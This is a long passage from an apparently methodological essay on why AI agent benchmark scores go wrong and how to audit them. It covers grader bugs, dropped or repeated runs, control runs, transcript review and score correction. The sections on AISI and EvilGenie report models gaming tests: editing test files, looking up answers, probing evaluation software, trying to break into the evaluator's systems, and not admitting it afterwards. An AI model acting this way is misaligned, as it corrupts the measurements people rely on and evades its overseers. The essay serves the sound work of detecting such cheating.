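*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a bug of this kind in Chen's own harness for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. To grade an attempt, τ-bench's code records a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it. It then resets the database, runs the reference solution and compares the two results, but it never restores the agent's version. This is harmless in τ-bench's own harness, which grades each attempt once. Chen's harness graded attempts separately, after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution's results, so the grader was comparing the reference solution with itself.

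Four agents averaged 94.3% over 4,320 attempts. The provider didn't offer fixed versions of the models, so Chen couldn't repeat the attempts exactly and instead replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database. The corrected average was 65.5%. The replay seems reliable, since all 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals character for character.

The grading bug added between 24.0 and 33.6 points, depending on the agent. Without it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to about 64% and from first place to third, though its original lead was small enough to have been chance. A grader that passes nearly everything adds the most points to the models that fail most often, so it distorts comparisons between models as well as their scores.

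An older case is Reflection 70B, which Matt Shumer announced in September 2024 as the world's best open-source model. Outside evaluators couldn't reproduce its scores. About a month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024), Chaudhary found a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an external API. Correcting it lowered the MATH score from 79.7% to 70.8% and the GSM8K score from 99.2% to 95.2%. Four other scores changed by less than 3 points, two of them upwards. Some critics remained unsatisfied, and one pointed out that Chaudhary could have used the month to train a different model. Publishing a fingerprint of the model files at launch would have ruled that out.

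In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer could write programs for graphics chips that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions. Outsiders couldn't confirm this, and Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged a memory flaw in its evaluation code, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) describes. In some cases, the flaw had let the system avoid the check for correct results. Because the system searched for whatever scored best, it was likely to find such a flaw eventually. The threefold slowdown is one user's result, so it can't serve as a corrected figure for all of Sakana's programs.

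Bugs can also enter after the grading. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model should complete half the time. METR computes it by fitting a curve to the model's passes and failures:

**chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))**

METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate against the time each task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the code contained a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model's success falls to 50%, and a flatter curve reaches that point at a longer task length. When METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude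 Opus 4.6, then the longest of any model, was 11 hours 59 minutes. Reading every transcript would not have revealed the mistake, because it didn't affect which attempts passed or failed.

Scoring bugs can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues list a bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses. The bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. But evaluators probably look harder for bugs after a disappointing score than after an impressive one, so bugs that raise scores may take longer to find.

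### When the label doesn't match the run

An evaluator can also mislabel a correct measurement, for example by using the wrong version or part of a test. A score on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2 isn't comparable with one on the original. Leaving out even a small part of a test can matter. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of the public tasks involve. Even if that's right, two evaluators who used different parts of the set would report very different horizons for this model.

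The model tested may also differ from the one named. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared successive versions of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The score for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's internal version of a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was looking into restoring the lower figure. Both figures may be accurate, but an outside evaluator could test only the model that scored 5.5%.

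The scaffold, or set of tools the model uses, also needs a label. In the same announcement, Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The test's makers confirmed a score of 99.9% with an especially powerful scaffold but measured 63% with their standard one, so an evaluator who got 63% with the standard scaffold wouldn't have made a mistake.

With hosted models, the evaluator must trust the provider about which model is answering. Users suspected that the hosted Reflection 70B was forwarding their questions to Anthropic's Claude, but Chaudhary denied this. If a model's files are public, evaluators can run the same questions on their own copy and compare the results.

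### Which attempts count

Suppose a model tries 100 tasks, passes 50, gets 30 wrong and runs out of time on 20. Its score is 50%. If the evaluator drops the timeouts as missing data, the score becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, although the model solved no more tasks. C could have turned a true pass rate of 64% into 82% by dropping 22 of every 100 attempts, if all 22 were failures.

It is fair to repeat a run that failed because the evaluator's server crashed or the model's provider was offline. *ThunderSync* (2026) sensibly counts mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets as the agent's failures, and requires the evaluator to repeat any attempt spoiled by an infrastructure fault. Under its rule, if a task never becomes available, the evaluation is incomplete, and the evaluator may not remove the task to improve the score.

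Other evaluators handle incomplete runs differently. *Group of Skills* (2026) leaves infrastructure failures out of the average, while *SkillsBench* (2026) counts every run without a result as zero. The choice hardly matters for *SkillsBench*, because only 0.8% of its 9,396 attempts had no result. It could matter a great deal on Terminal-Bench, where *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of how agents fail, filtered out about 27% of attempts as infrastructure failures.

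Losses that large leave a score very uncertain. If a model passes 60% of the remaining 73% of attempts, its pass rate over all attempts could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how many of the lost ones would have passed. It is risky to assume that they would have passed at the same rate as the rest, because harder tasks tend to take longer, which gives the infrastructure more time to fail. Timeouts aren't always failures either. In the same data, 11.8% of the timed-out attempts that the harness graded had already done enough to pass.

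Repeating spoiled attempts avoids this uncertainty but can introduce its own bias. Suppose a model passes each task half the time, and the evaluator blames the infrastructure for half of the failures and reruns them. Half of the reruns pass, which adds 12.5 points and again brings the score to 62.5%. To prevent this, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a fault without looking at the score, and apply the same rule to passes.

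*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, shows how to report reruns. For its eight main agents, it lists 768 scored runs, 65 valid runs that weren't used, and 345 runs that were replaced or continued after provider failures, cancellations or other errors. The benchmark keeps the three most recent valid runs for each task, whatever their scores, so nobody can pick the best ones.

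Counting a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds can raise a score. If a model passes a task half the time, it has a 6.25% chance (0.5^4) of failing four times in a row, so it will pass at least once in four tries 93.75% of the time. On a test made up entirely of such tasks, the score would rise from 50% to 93.75%.

The increase from counting the best of several attempts is smaller on real tests, because a model always passes some tasks and never passes others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, never passed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed ones half the time, its score would be 50% with one attempt and about 65% with the best of four.

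### Publishing the best of several variants

Developers often have to choose which of several candidate versions of a model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied how this affected Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena's scores are ratings computed from votes rather than pass rates, but choosing the highest score biases both in the same way.

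"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Outsiders can't calculate a corrected score for Meta because they can't see the private results. The researchers instead submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company that published only the 1069 would have reported a lucky result as the model's ability, when the best estimate for both copies is about 1060.

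Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between them, in which case a developer would be right to release the better version. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but the result for identical copies is what we would expect statistically anyway.

The same calculation works for pass rates. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the highest score will be about 4.4 points too high on average. To correct for this, the developer can use the first scores to choose a version, then test that version again and publish the new score. The developer also has to release the same version it tested, and Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee this.

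### Control runs

Evaluators can catch many of these mistakes by running the harness on something whose correct score they already know. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of financial work in the construction industry, used two such controls. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 40 tasks, and the reference solutions passed all 40.

The do-nothing agent catches graders that are too generous. It would have exposed Chen's bug, because the faulty harness accepted the database left by an agent that had only said goodbye. It would also help with a flaw like Sakana's, since Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes GPU programs that do nothing and still pass because the evaluation code reads a result from reused memory. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller gap in τ-bench's retail section, where the grader passed a do-nothing agent on 6% of the tasks.

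Testing with a do-nothing agent may not reveal a broken check if another check fails the agent first. Chen therefore added an agent that says the right words without doing the work. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scanned financial records, similarly confirms that a known wrong answer fails.

The reference solutions can expose a harness that rejects correct work or lacks something the task needs, but not a grader that passes everything. When Chen deliberately put seven kinds of defect into a grader, the reference solutions never caught one that all the other checks had missed. The do-nothing control caught some over-generous graders that every other check missed. Neither control detected when the grader's decision depended on the order in which it scored the attempts. Detecting that required a separate check that changed the order.

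Counting mistakes also don't show up in either control. A do-nothing agent still scores 0% if the evaluator drops some of its failures, and a perfect solution still scores 100% if it gets extra attempts. To find these mistakes, the evaluator needs to run a model that passes some tasks and fails others, preferably an older one with a well-established score.

Measurement laboratories do something similar with a check standard, a stable object that they measure repeatedly. If a metal weight that has always measured 100 grams suddenly measures 103, the laboratory examines the scale before weighing anything else. Earlier readings show how much the result normally varies, so the laboratory can recognize an unusual change.

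For a test of 500 tasks, the established score and the new one might each have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, so a gap of more than about 6 points is worth investigating. That threshold would catch an 18-point error but not a 3-point one. Comparing scores this way is practical, since Epoch AI has matched most developers' scores on GPQA Diamond in its own runs.

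When evaluators check their procedure on a model with an established score, it's safer to use a model whose files they keep, because the provider of a hosted model can change it without notice. The established score also has to come from a different harness, or both scores may reflect the same fault.

An old model may also fail to trigger the error. METR's mistake had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models. In Cursor's study, blocking access to the published fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro by less than a point but lowered Opus 4.8's by about 14. An evaluator who had checked the open harness only with Opus 4.6 would have concluded that it worked properly. A second known model that is nearly as capable as the new one is therefore worth including.

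| Mistake | Do-nothing agent | Reference solutions | Model with a known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes nearly everything | Catches it | Miss it | Catches it |
| Grader rejects correct work | Misses it | Catch it | Catches it if the effect is large |
| Failed runs dropped | Misses it | Miss it | Catches it if the known model has many such runs |
| Best of several attempts counted as one | Misses it | Miss it | Usually catches it |
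| Wrong version or part of the test | Usually misses it | Catch it if the solutions no longer fit | Catches it if the difficulty differs |
| New model isn't the one named | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it |
| Best of several variants published | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it |

No control run can catch the last two mistakes, because they can occur even when the harness works perfectly. Other evaluators can find them only if they know exactly what the evaluator ran and what it chose not to publish.

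### What another evaluator needs to repeat the run

CAISI learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without the internet access that CAISI allowed, because the benchmark's documentation didn't state a preferred setting. To repeat a run without that kind of detective work, another evaluator needs the following:

| Part of the run | What to publish |
|---|---|
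| Model | Full name and version, provider, date, reasoning effort, sampling settings |
| Tasks | Version of the test, part used, list of tasks, any repairs or omissions |
| Environment | Saved image, software versions, network access and permitted sites |
| Scaffold | Code version, all prompts, tools, limits on steps, tokens, time and cost |
| Grader | Code version and when it runs, or the judging model's name, prompt and rubric |
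| Attempts | Number per task, how they combine into a score, rule for reruns |
| Run counts | Passes, failures, timeouts, infrastructure faults, reruns, exclusions |
| Analysis | Code that turns the results into the score, and the uncertainty |
| Selection | How many variants and set-ups the evaluator tried, and how it chose among them |

Evaluators can report much of their procedure briefly. Epoch AI has published the sampling settings, the prompt template and the model's full name in the same table as each score. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a test of healthcare work, states in two sentences the reasoning effort, the ban on web tools, the limits on network access and the single scored attempt at each of 75 tasks.

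Even a complete list won't always be enough. *TreasuryQA Bench* relies on an outside company's document-reading service, and the tools the service offered changed during the test. Nobody can now recreate those conditions exactly, so anyone checking the score has to rely on the transcripts.

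## Auditing the transcripts

Control runs test the harness, but somebody has to read the transcripts to find out how a new model got its passes. Suppose C's test has 500 tasks with one attempt each, so a score of 82 means 410 passes. The audit has to estimate how many of those passes came from tainted runs, meaning runs where a pass can't be credited to the ability under test.

Two guides from 2026 describe how to audit transcripts, and they agree on the main steps. Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer procedure based on practice at several evaluators, including CAISI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

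### From a question to a rubric

The auditor first decides what question to answer, because that determines how much evidence the audit needs. If the question is whether a model ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough, so the search should avoid misses even if it raises many false alarms. Estimating how much C's score of 82 is inflated is harder, because every missed tainted run leaves the corrected score too high and every false alarm makes it too low.

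The auditor also needs a definition of a tainted run that two readers would apply the same way. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three conditions: the test exposed a shortcut, the model used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. A model that opens a file containing the answer but submits its own work doesn't meet the second condition, and one that copies the answer but still fails doesn't meet the third. The paper makes an exception for grader faults, such as passing an empty submission. This inflates the score even though the model did nothing suspicious, so an auditor who looks only for bad behaviour will miss it.

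Next, the auditor checks that the transcripts contain the full instructions, the model's actions, the tool outputs, the submission and the grader's decision. Without the instructions, for example, nobody can tell whether a web search broke the rules. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct what the model saw, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions.

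The transcripts should also add up to the published score. C's files should contain 500 attempts plus any reruns, and the grader's decisions should give 410 passes. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs when they prepare their data. That may be fine for studying how models behave, but in this audit it could hide failures that C left out of its count.

The next step is to read some transcripts closely. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking where trouble is likely, such as successes with suspiciously few steps or hard tasks solved by a model that failed easier ones. The sample doesn't need to be representative at this stage. AISI did a check of this kind on 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. It looked for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have pointed to a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none.

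The auditor turns the notes from this reading into a rubric, the written rules for labelling each transcript. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with rules that are too broad, such as flagging every internet search, because reviewers can discard false alarms later but may never see a case that the first version missed. CAISI then narrowed its rules for each benchmark by adding examples of what to flag and what to allow. On CVE-Bench, a model may download the target software's source code but may not look up a detailed analysis of the flaw.

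### Running the judging model and checking its labels

A judging model can apply the rubric to far more transcripts than people can read. CAISI found that judging models detected unintended solutions much more reliably when they also had the reference solution. Hacking tasks have flags hidden in many different places, and without the solution, the models sometimes misclassified the intended route as a shortcut. A judging model may also treat any unfamiliar approach as suspect, so the final rubric has to allow for legitimate alternatives.

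It's less clear whether the judging model should see the outcome. Cursor hid it to avoid biasing its judging model, but CAISI revealed it because its judging models struggled to tell from the transcript whether an attempt had succeeded. An auditor can avoid the problem by asking the judging model only how the tested model reached its answer, then using a simple program to match the labels with the grader's decisions. It's also worth removing the tested model's name, since Dubois and colleagues note that judging models sometimes favour their own work or that of similar models.

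Judging models can overlook things in the middle of long transcripts, so it helps to split the transcripts into parts. They sometimes report things that aren't there. Requiring message numbers for every claim helps prevent this and lets a person find the evidence quickly. CAISI also combines the labels of several judging models. When the models disagree, the rule may be unclear or the case may need a human decision.

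People who haven't seen the judging model's labels then label a held-out set of transcripts that nobody used to write the rubric. The set has to include transcripts that the judging model didn't flag, or people won't find the cases the model missed.

Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for refusals, where a model declines to do the task. A keyword search missed many of them because models refuse in different words. A judging model did much better, and its labels matched human ones on 99.0% of 400 transcripts. After seeing the results, the researchers refined one definition and compared the new labels with the same human ones, so the second comparison wasn't a held-out test. A strict audit would have used fresh transcripts. Refusals are also easier to recognise than a copied fix, so 99% is too much to expect from a search for tainted runs.

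The final step is to count the tainted runs separately among passes and failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if nearly all the tainted runs are failures, they have barely raised the score.

### How many passes to read

If a share p of the passes is tainted, the chance that a random sample of n passes contains none is (1 − p)^n. The largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

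**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For 60 passes, that gives 4.9%. Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* gives a shortcut. If an experiment sees no events, the true expected number is below 3 with 95% confidence, and 3 in 60 is 5%. Five percent of the passes is about 4 points of a score of 82.

| Random passes read, none tainted | Share that could still be tainted | Points of a score of 82 |
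|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 16.9 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7.8 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.0 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.8 |

These bounds are slightly too cautious for C, because the sample comes from only 410 passes. After 60 clean passes in the sample, at most 18 of the 410 could plausibly be tainted, which is 3.6 points.

If tainted runs account for all 18 of C's extra points, as in the first row, they make up 22% of its passes, and a random sample of 13 passes has a 96% chance of including at least one tainted run. An auditor can therefore test the most worrying explanation in a day or two. Ruling out a small amount of inflation requires reading far more transcripts.

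Finding tainted runs in the sample leaves more uncertainty than finding none. If three of 60 sampled passes are tainted, the estimate for all passes is 5%, but the true share could be as high as 12%, which would be 10 points of the score. The sample also has to be random, so the suspicious transcripts from the earlier reading can't count towards it. If the evaluator ran each task several times, the auditor should sample tasks instead of attempts, because a loophole in one task can taint every attempt at it.

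This assumes that the reader recognises every tainted run. If a judging model that catches only 76% of tainted runs reads the transcripts instead, and it flags none of 60 passing runs, about 6.4% of all passing runs could still be tainted, or about 5 points of the score.

The auditor should check every pass when the test is small or the score is close to a threshold. On a small test like Cybench, a single tainted pass can add 2.5 points, and sampling saves little work. C's true score would fall below the safeguards threshold of 75 only if 36 passes were tainted, and a clean sample of about 32 makes that many unlikely. If C had scored 76, six tainted passes would be enough, and the auditor would need a clean sample of about 150 of the 380 passes to make that unlikely. Reading the rest would then be modest extra work.

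A full check also makes sense once a sample has turned up a tainted run, or when other evaluators are about to use the score as their reference. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour as rare as cheating. A judging model can screen every passing run, so people need to read only the ones it flags and a random sample of the others, rather than all 410 transcripts in full.

### What the model's own account leaves out

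AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, gives good evidence against relying on asking the model whether it cheated or on reading only its reasoning, though either would be much less work. The paper covers AISI's own hacking tests, in which a model has to find a flag while staying within stated limits. AISI used a judging model to search the transcripts for actions that broke those limits.

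Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The five that AISI names are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Common attempts included searching the web for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software. In one case, where AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more than its capability.

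When AISI asked the models about their actions, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The visible reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for these actions. AISI couldn't include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. In other transcripts, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

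An auditor should rely mainly on actions and tool outputs. An admission in the model's reasoning is useful evidence, but the absence of one means very little.

AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the judging model may have missed some attempts. AISI estimated the miss rate from examples that people had identified by hand. This estimate can't account for cheating that people also fail to notice, so the real miss rate may be higher.

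An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds, so scores can be sound even if every model tried to cheat. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results include successful cheating. However, AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the detection methods compare

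*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could edit everything in its working folder, including the tests and the program that ran them. The researchers withheld some tests, checked for changes to the test files, and had language models judge the final code. People then reviewed the runs flagged by any of these methods.

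The held-out tests were of limited use. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were cheating, three used rough methods that work only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three rough solutions from Claude Code passed every test, including the held-out ones. The check on test files flagged six runs by Gemini, but its solution was correct in all six, so changing the test files hadn't gained it a pass.

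Models used as judges did better. Across 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 real cases and raised 3 false alarms. Both misses were on problems where one of the tests was wrong. GPT-5 couldn't see the tests, so code written to match a wrong test may have looked like an ordinary mistake. With only 12 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 45%. People also checked only some of the unflagged runs, so there may have been other misses.

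Longer work is harder to judge than short contest programs. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's detection had the same miss rate of 16.7% on more complex tasks, but a false-alarm rate of 4.6% instead of 1%. METR found cheating in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. At those rates, a judging model would catch 15 of the 18 and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs, so about 7 in 10 flags would be wrong. People therefore have to read the flagged runs before anyone takes points off a score.

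Shao and colleagues gave their judging model more material: the rules of the test, selected parts of the transcript, the submission and the grading record. It had to cite evidence that the tested model had used a shortcut and received credit for it, and software rejected any citation that didn't match the records. They tested the judging model on 53 hand-labelled runs of Frontier Science, a research benchmark on which agents often found the source paper and copied from it. It flagged 29 of 38 copied answers (76%) and 2 of 12 honest ones. About 94% of its flags were right, but most of the answers in this sample were copied. On a test with less copying, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

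| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 flagged solutions were cheating | Honest mistakes fail, and some rough solutions pass |
| Check for edited test files | 6 runs flagged, none of which had gained a pass | Misses cheating that leaves the files alone |
| Judging model reads the final code | Missed 2 of 12 cases | Can't see how the model got there |
| Judging model reads the run's records | Missed 9 of 38 cases | Needs complete records |
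| Asking the model | Called its cheating wrong less than half the time | Depends on the model's honesty and understanding |
| Reading visible reasoning | Often didn't mention the cheating | Some models write little or none |

The results come from different tasks and models, so small differences between the rows mean nothing. It makes sense to use several methods and read the cases where they disagree.

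The rate of tainted runs on one test doesn't predict the rate on another either. Shao and colleagues applied their method to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, and the share with a confirmed problem ranged from 0% to 67%. For five of the benchmarks, they had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so those shares don't describe the whole benchmark. The hardest cases to spot looked like good programming. In one speed test, the agent's program saved its results during the warm-up and reused them in the timed run. Programmers often save results for reuse, so only someone who also knows how the harness measures time would see the problem.

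### Why auditing only surprising scores biases results

Auditing only the surprising scores can make the scores as a whole less accurate, even if every audit is correct. Barlow describes this habit among particle physicists. When a result disagrees with theory or with other experiments, they look for a bug and usually find one. The bugs are real, but the physicists stop looking once the result agrees, whether or not they have found all the errors.

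Suppose many evaluators test a model whose true ability is 70, and errors raise half of their scores to 80 and lower the other half to 60. The average is still correct. If auditors examine only the 80s and correct them all to 70, the average falls to 65, even though each correction is right. Likewise, if they examine and correct only the 60s, the average rises to 75.

Kirgis and colleagues' audit of τ-Bench's airline tasks examined agents' failures but not their passes. They started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that stronger agents were relatively more likely to fail. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the failures were the agents' fault, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors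 in the database or the grading.

Removing those tasks raises the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents must have averaged only 1.6% on them. Faulty tasks would produce such a low average, but so would checking for faults first in the tasks that hardly any agents passed. If the researchers mistook a few very hard tasks for faulty ones, 40.0% is too high.

Kirgis and colleagues also instructed the judging models to stop unless the benchmark had marked the run as a failure, so the models could find correct work that the grader had rejected but not wrong work that it had passed. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed 38% of the same airline tasks, so wrong work does pass. The rubric suited Kirgis and colleagues' question of how much ability the benchmark had missed. But the 40.0% has been corrected only for wrongly failed runs, so it shouldn't serve as a reference score.

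Other audits have the same limit. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. They acknowledge that their review did not measure how many runs were wrongly recorded as passes. AISI's manual review of its hacking transcripts also began with failures.

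It still makes sense to start with C, because the highest score is the most likely to be inflated. But if the auditor finds enough tainted runs to bring C down to 64, they might end the audit because the score now matches A and B. They would then miss weak elicitation in all three set-ups, or a fault in the test they share. The auditor should apply one rubric to randomly chosen passes and failures from all three evaluators, and decide in advance how many to read.

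Physicists have a stronger safeguard called blind analysis, in which researchers settle their methods before they see the result. Social psychologist Robert MacCoun and physicist Saul Perlmutter called for its wider use in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. Stanford News (2015) explains that a computer holds the true results but shows the researchers a version with added noise, a hidden shift or scrambled labels. The researchers can do more analysis after seeing the real results, but they have to report it separately as less credible.

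Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes how the KTeV experiment hid its result from the team analyzing it. The software added a secret constant to the result and either kept or reversed its sign, without revealing which, so the team couldn't tell whether a change in method was moving the answer up or down. KTeV uncovered the real result only a week before announcing it.

A transcript audit can use a simpler form of blinding. A colleague draws the sample, mixes passes and failures from A, B and C, and removes the evaluators' names and the grader's decisions. The colleague reveals which transcripts were which only after the auditor has labelled everything and settled the unclear cases. The blinding won't be perfect, since an experienced auditor may recognise a scaffold from its prompts.

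Not all physicists think blinding is worth the trouble. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe the evidence that bias affected past measurements as at least circumstantial. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that the sudden shifts in some published values came from better measurement techniques, and that blinding can make systematic errors harder to find. That concern is fair here too, because an auditor who can't see the grader's decisions won't notice that it passed an empty submission.

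An auditor should probably blind only part of the work. MacCoun suggests that in clinical trials, a separate team that can see the results should watch for danger to patients. Similarly, an auditor can explore one set of transcripts with everything visible and do the blind count on a different set.

### Who checks the checker

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that a judging model can make mistakes just as a grader can, so it needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it. Reading long transcripts is also expensive, and the evaluator could spend the money on more tasks or attempts instead.

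The disagreements between auditors are large enough to matter. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, but the researchers confirmed only 25. A separate human audit by Amazon flagged 24, and the two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. In Dong and colleagues' audit, two judging models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of the 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74, and 30 runs on which the models had agreed.

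Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. This seems right, but the search still isn't easy, since the judging model missed 9 of 38 copied answers.

Each round of checking usually matters less than the one before. Suppose a judging model flags 80 of C's 410 passes, and people read all 80 and misjudge 5% of them. Those four errors amount to 0.8 points on a 500-task benchmark. A second team could correct them, but chance alone gives a score of 82% on 500 tasks a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the auditor can reasonably stop after the first team's review.

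This works only for mistakes that the next checker would catch. If the judging model and the human reviewers all overlook the same kind of shortcut, more rounds won't help. The auditor can test for this by adding known tainted runs to the sample and counting how many the reviewers find. Dubois and colleagues suggest using made-up examples when real ones are rare. A sealed rerun is better because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the shortcut in a transcript.

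People can audit the transcripts in a manageable amount of time if they read selectively. Many of AISI's transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, and reading 10,000 words takes about 40 minutes at 250 words a minute. At that length, reading 60 passes would take 40 hours and reading all 410 would take about 270 hours. Reading 80 flagged passes and 60 unflagged ones would take about 93 hours, or less if reviewers can use the judging model's message numbers to go straight to the evidence.

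Spending the same money on more attempts would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't remove any inflation. If the model can look up the answers, running the test ten times only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

Evaluators can also publish their transcripts so that others can help audit them. CAISI notes that when people discovered that models could find fixes in SWE-bench's project histories, they were able to use the published transcripts to assess the effect on the leaderboard. Evaluators who can't publish everything because of commercial secrets or private test items can still release transcripts for a representative part of the test, or give outside auditors restricted access.

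## How to correct a score once tainted runs are found

After an audit flags transcripts, the evaluator still has to decide how many points to deduct. That depends on which flagged runs passed by using the shortcut, and on what the model would have done without it.

### A flag isn't yet a verdict

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming test in which a simulated user gives the agent instructions over several turns. After each batch of runs, an auditing agent checks the transcripts against a list of 13 conditions. Some concern the tested agent, such as using a task-specific answer from the web, and others concern the test itself, such as a judging model awarding a pass without a trustworthy test result. Any flag calls for a review, but the auditor marks the score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final result.

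Many flagged cheating attempts don't affect the score, because the agent finds the page blocked or copies the fix and still fails. The share of flagged runs can therefore be much larger than the amount by which cheating inflated the score. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, but AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published results. An evaluator who counted every flagged run as a failure could take up to 14 points off a score that needed no correction.

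It's harder to judge a run in which the agent found the answer, used it and passed, but might have passed without it. Sometimes the evaluator can settle this by running the grader on the code as it stood just before the lookup. If that code already passes, the agent didn't need the answer and the pass can stand. (UserSWE runs its tests after every turn, so part of this evidence is already recorded.) But if the agent looked up the answer before writing any code, the evaluator can't tell from the transcript what the agent would have written by itself.

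### Four ways to treat a tainted pass

Suppose the audit of C's run confirms that 90 of its 410 passes are tainted. Let U be the number of untainted passes, T the number of tainted ones and N the number of tasks. Let q be the share of the tainted passes that the model would have earned honestly. Then:

**corrected score = (U + qT) / N**

For C, U is 320, T is 90 and N is 500. Only q is unknown, and each way of treating the tainted passes amounts to a different value for it:

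| Treatment | Value of q | C's corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0% | 64.0% |
| Discard them | 78%, the pass rate on the other 410 tasks | 78.0% |
| Repeat them in a sealed harness | Measured (44% if 40 of the 90 pass) | 72.0% |
| Count them as successes | 100% | 82.0% |

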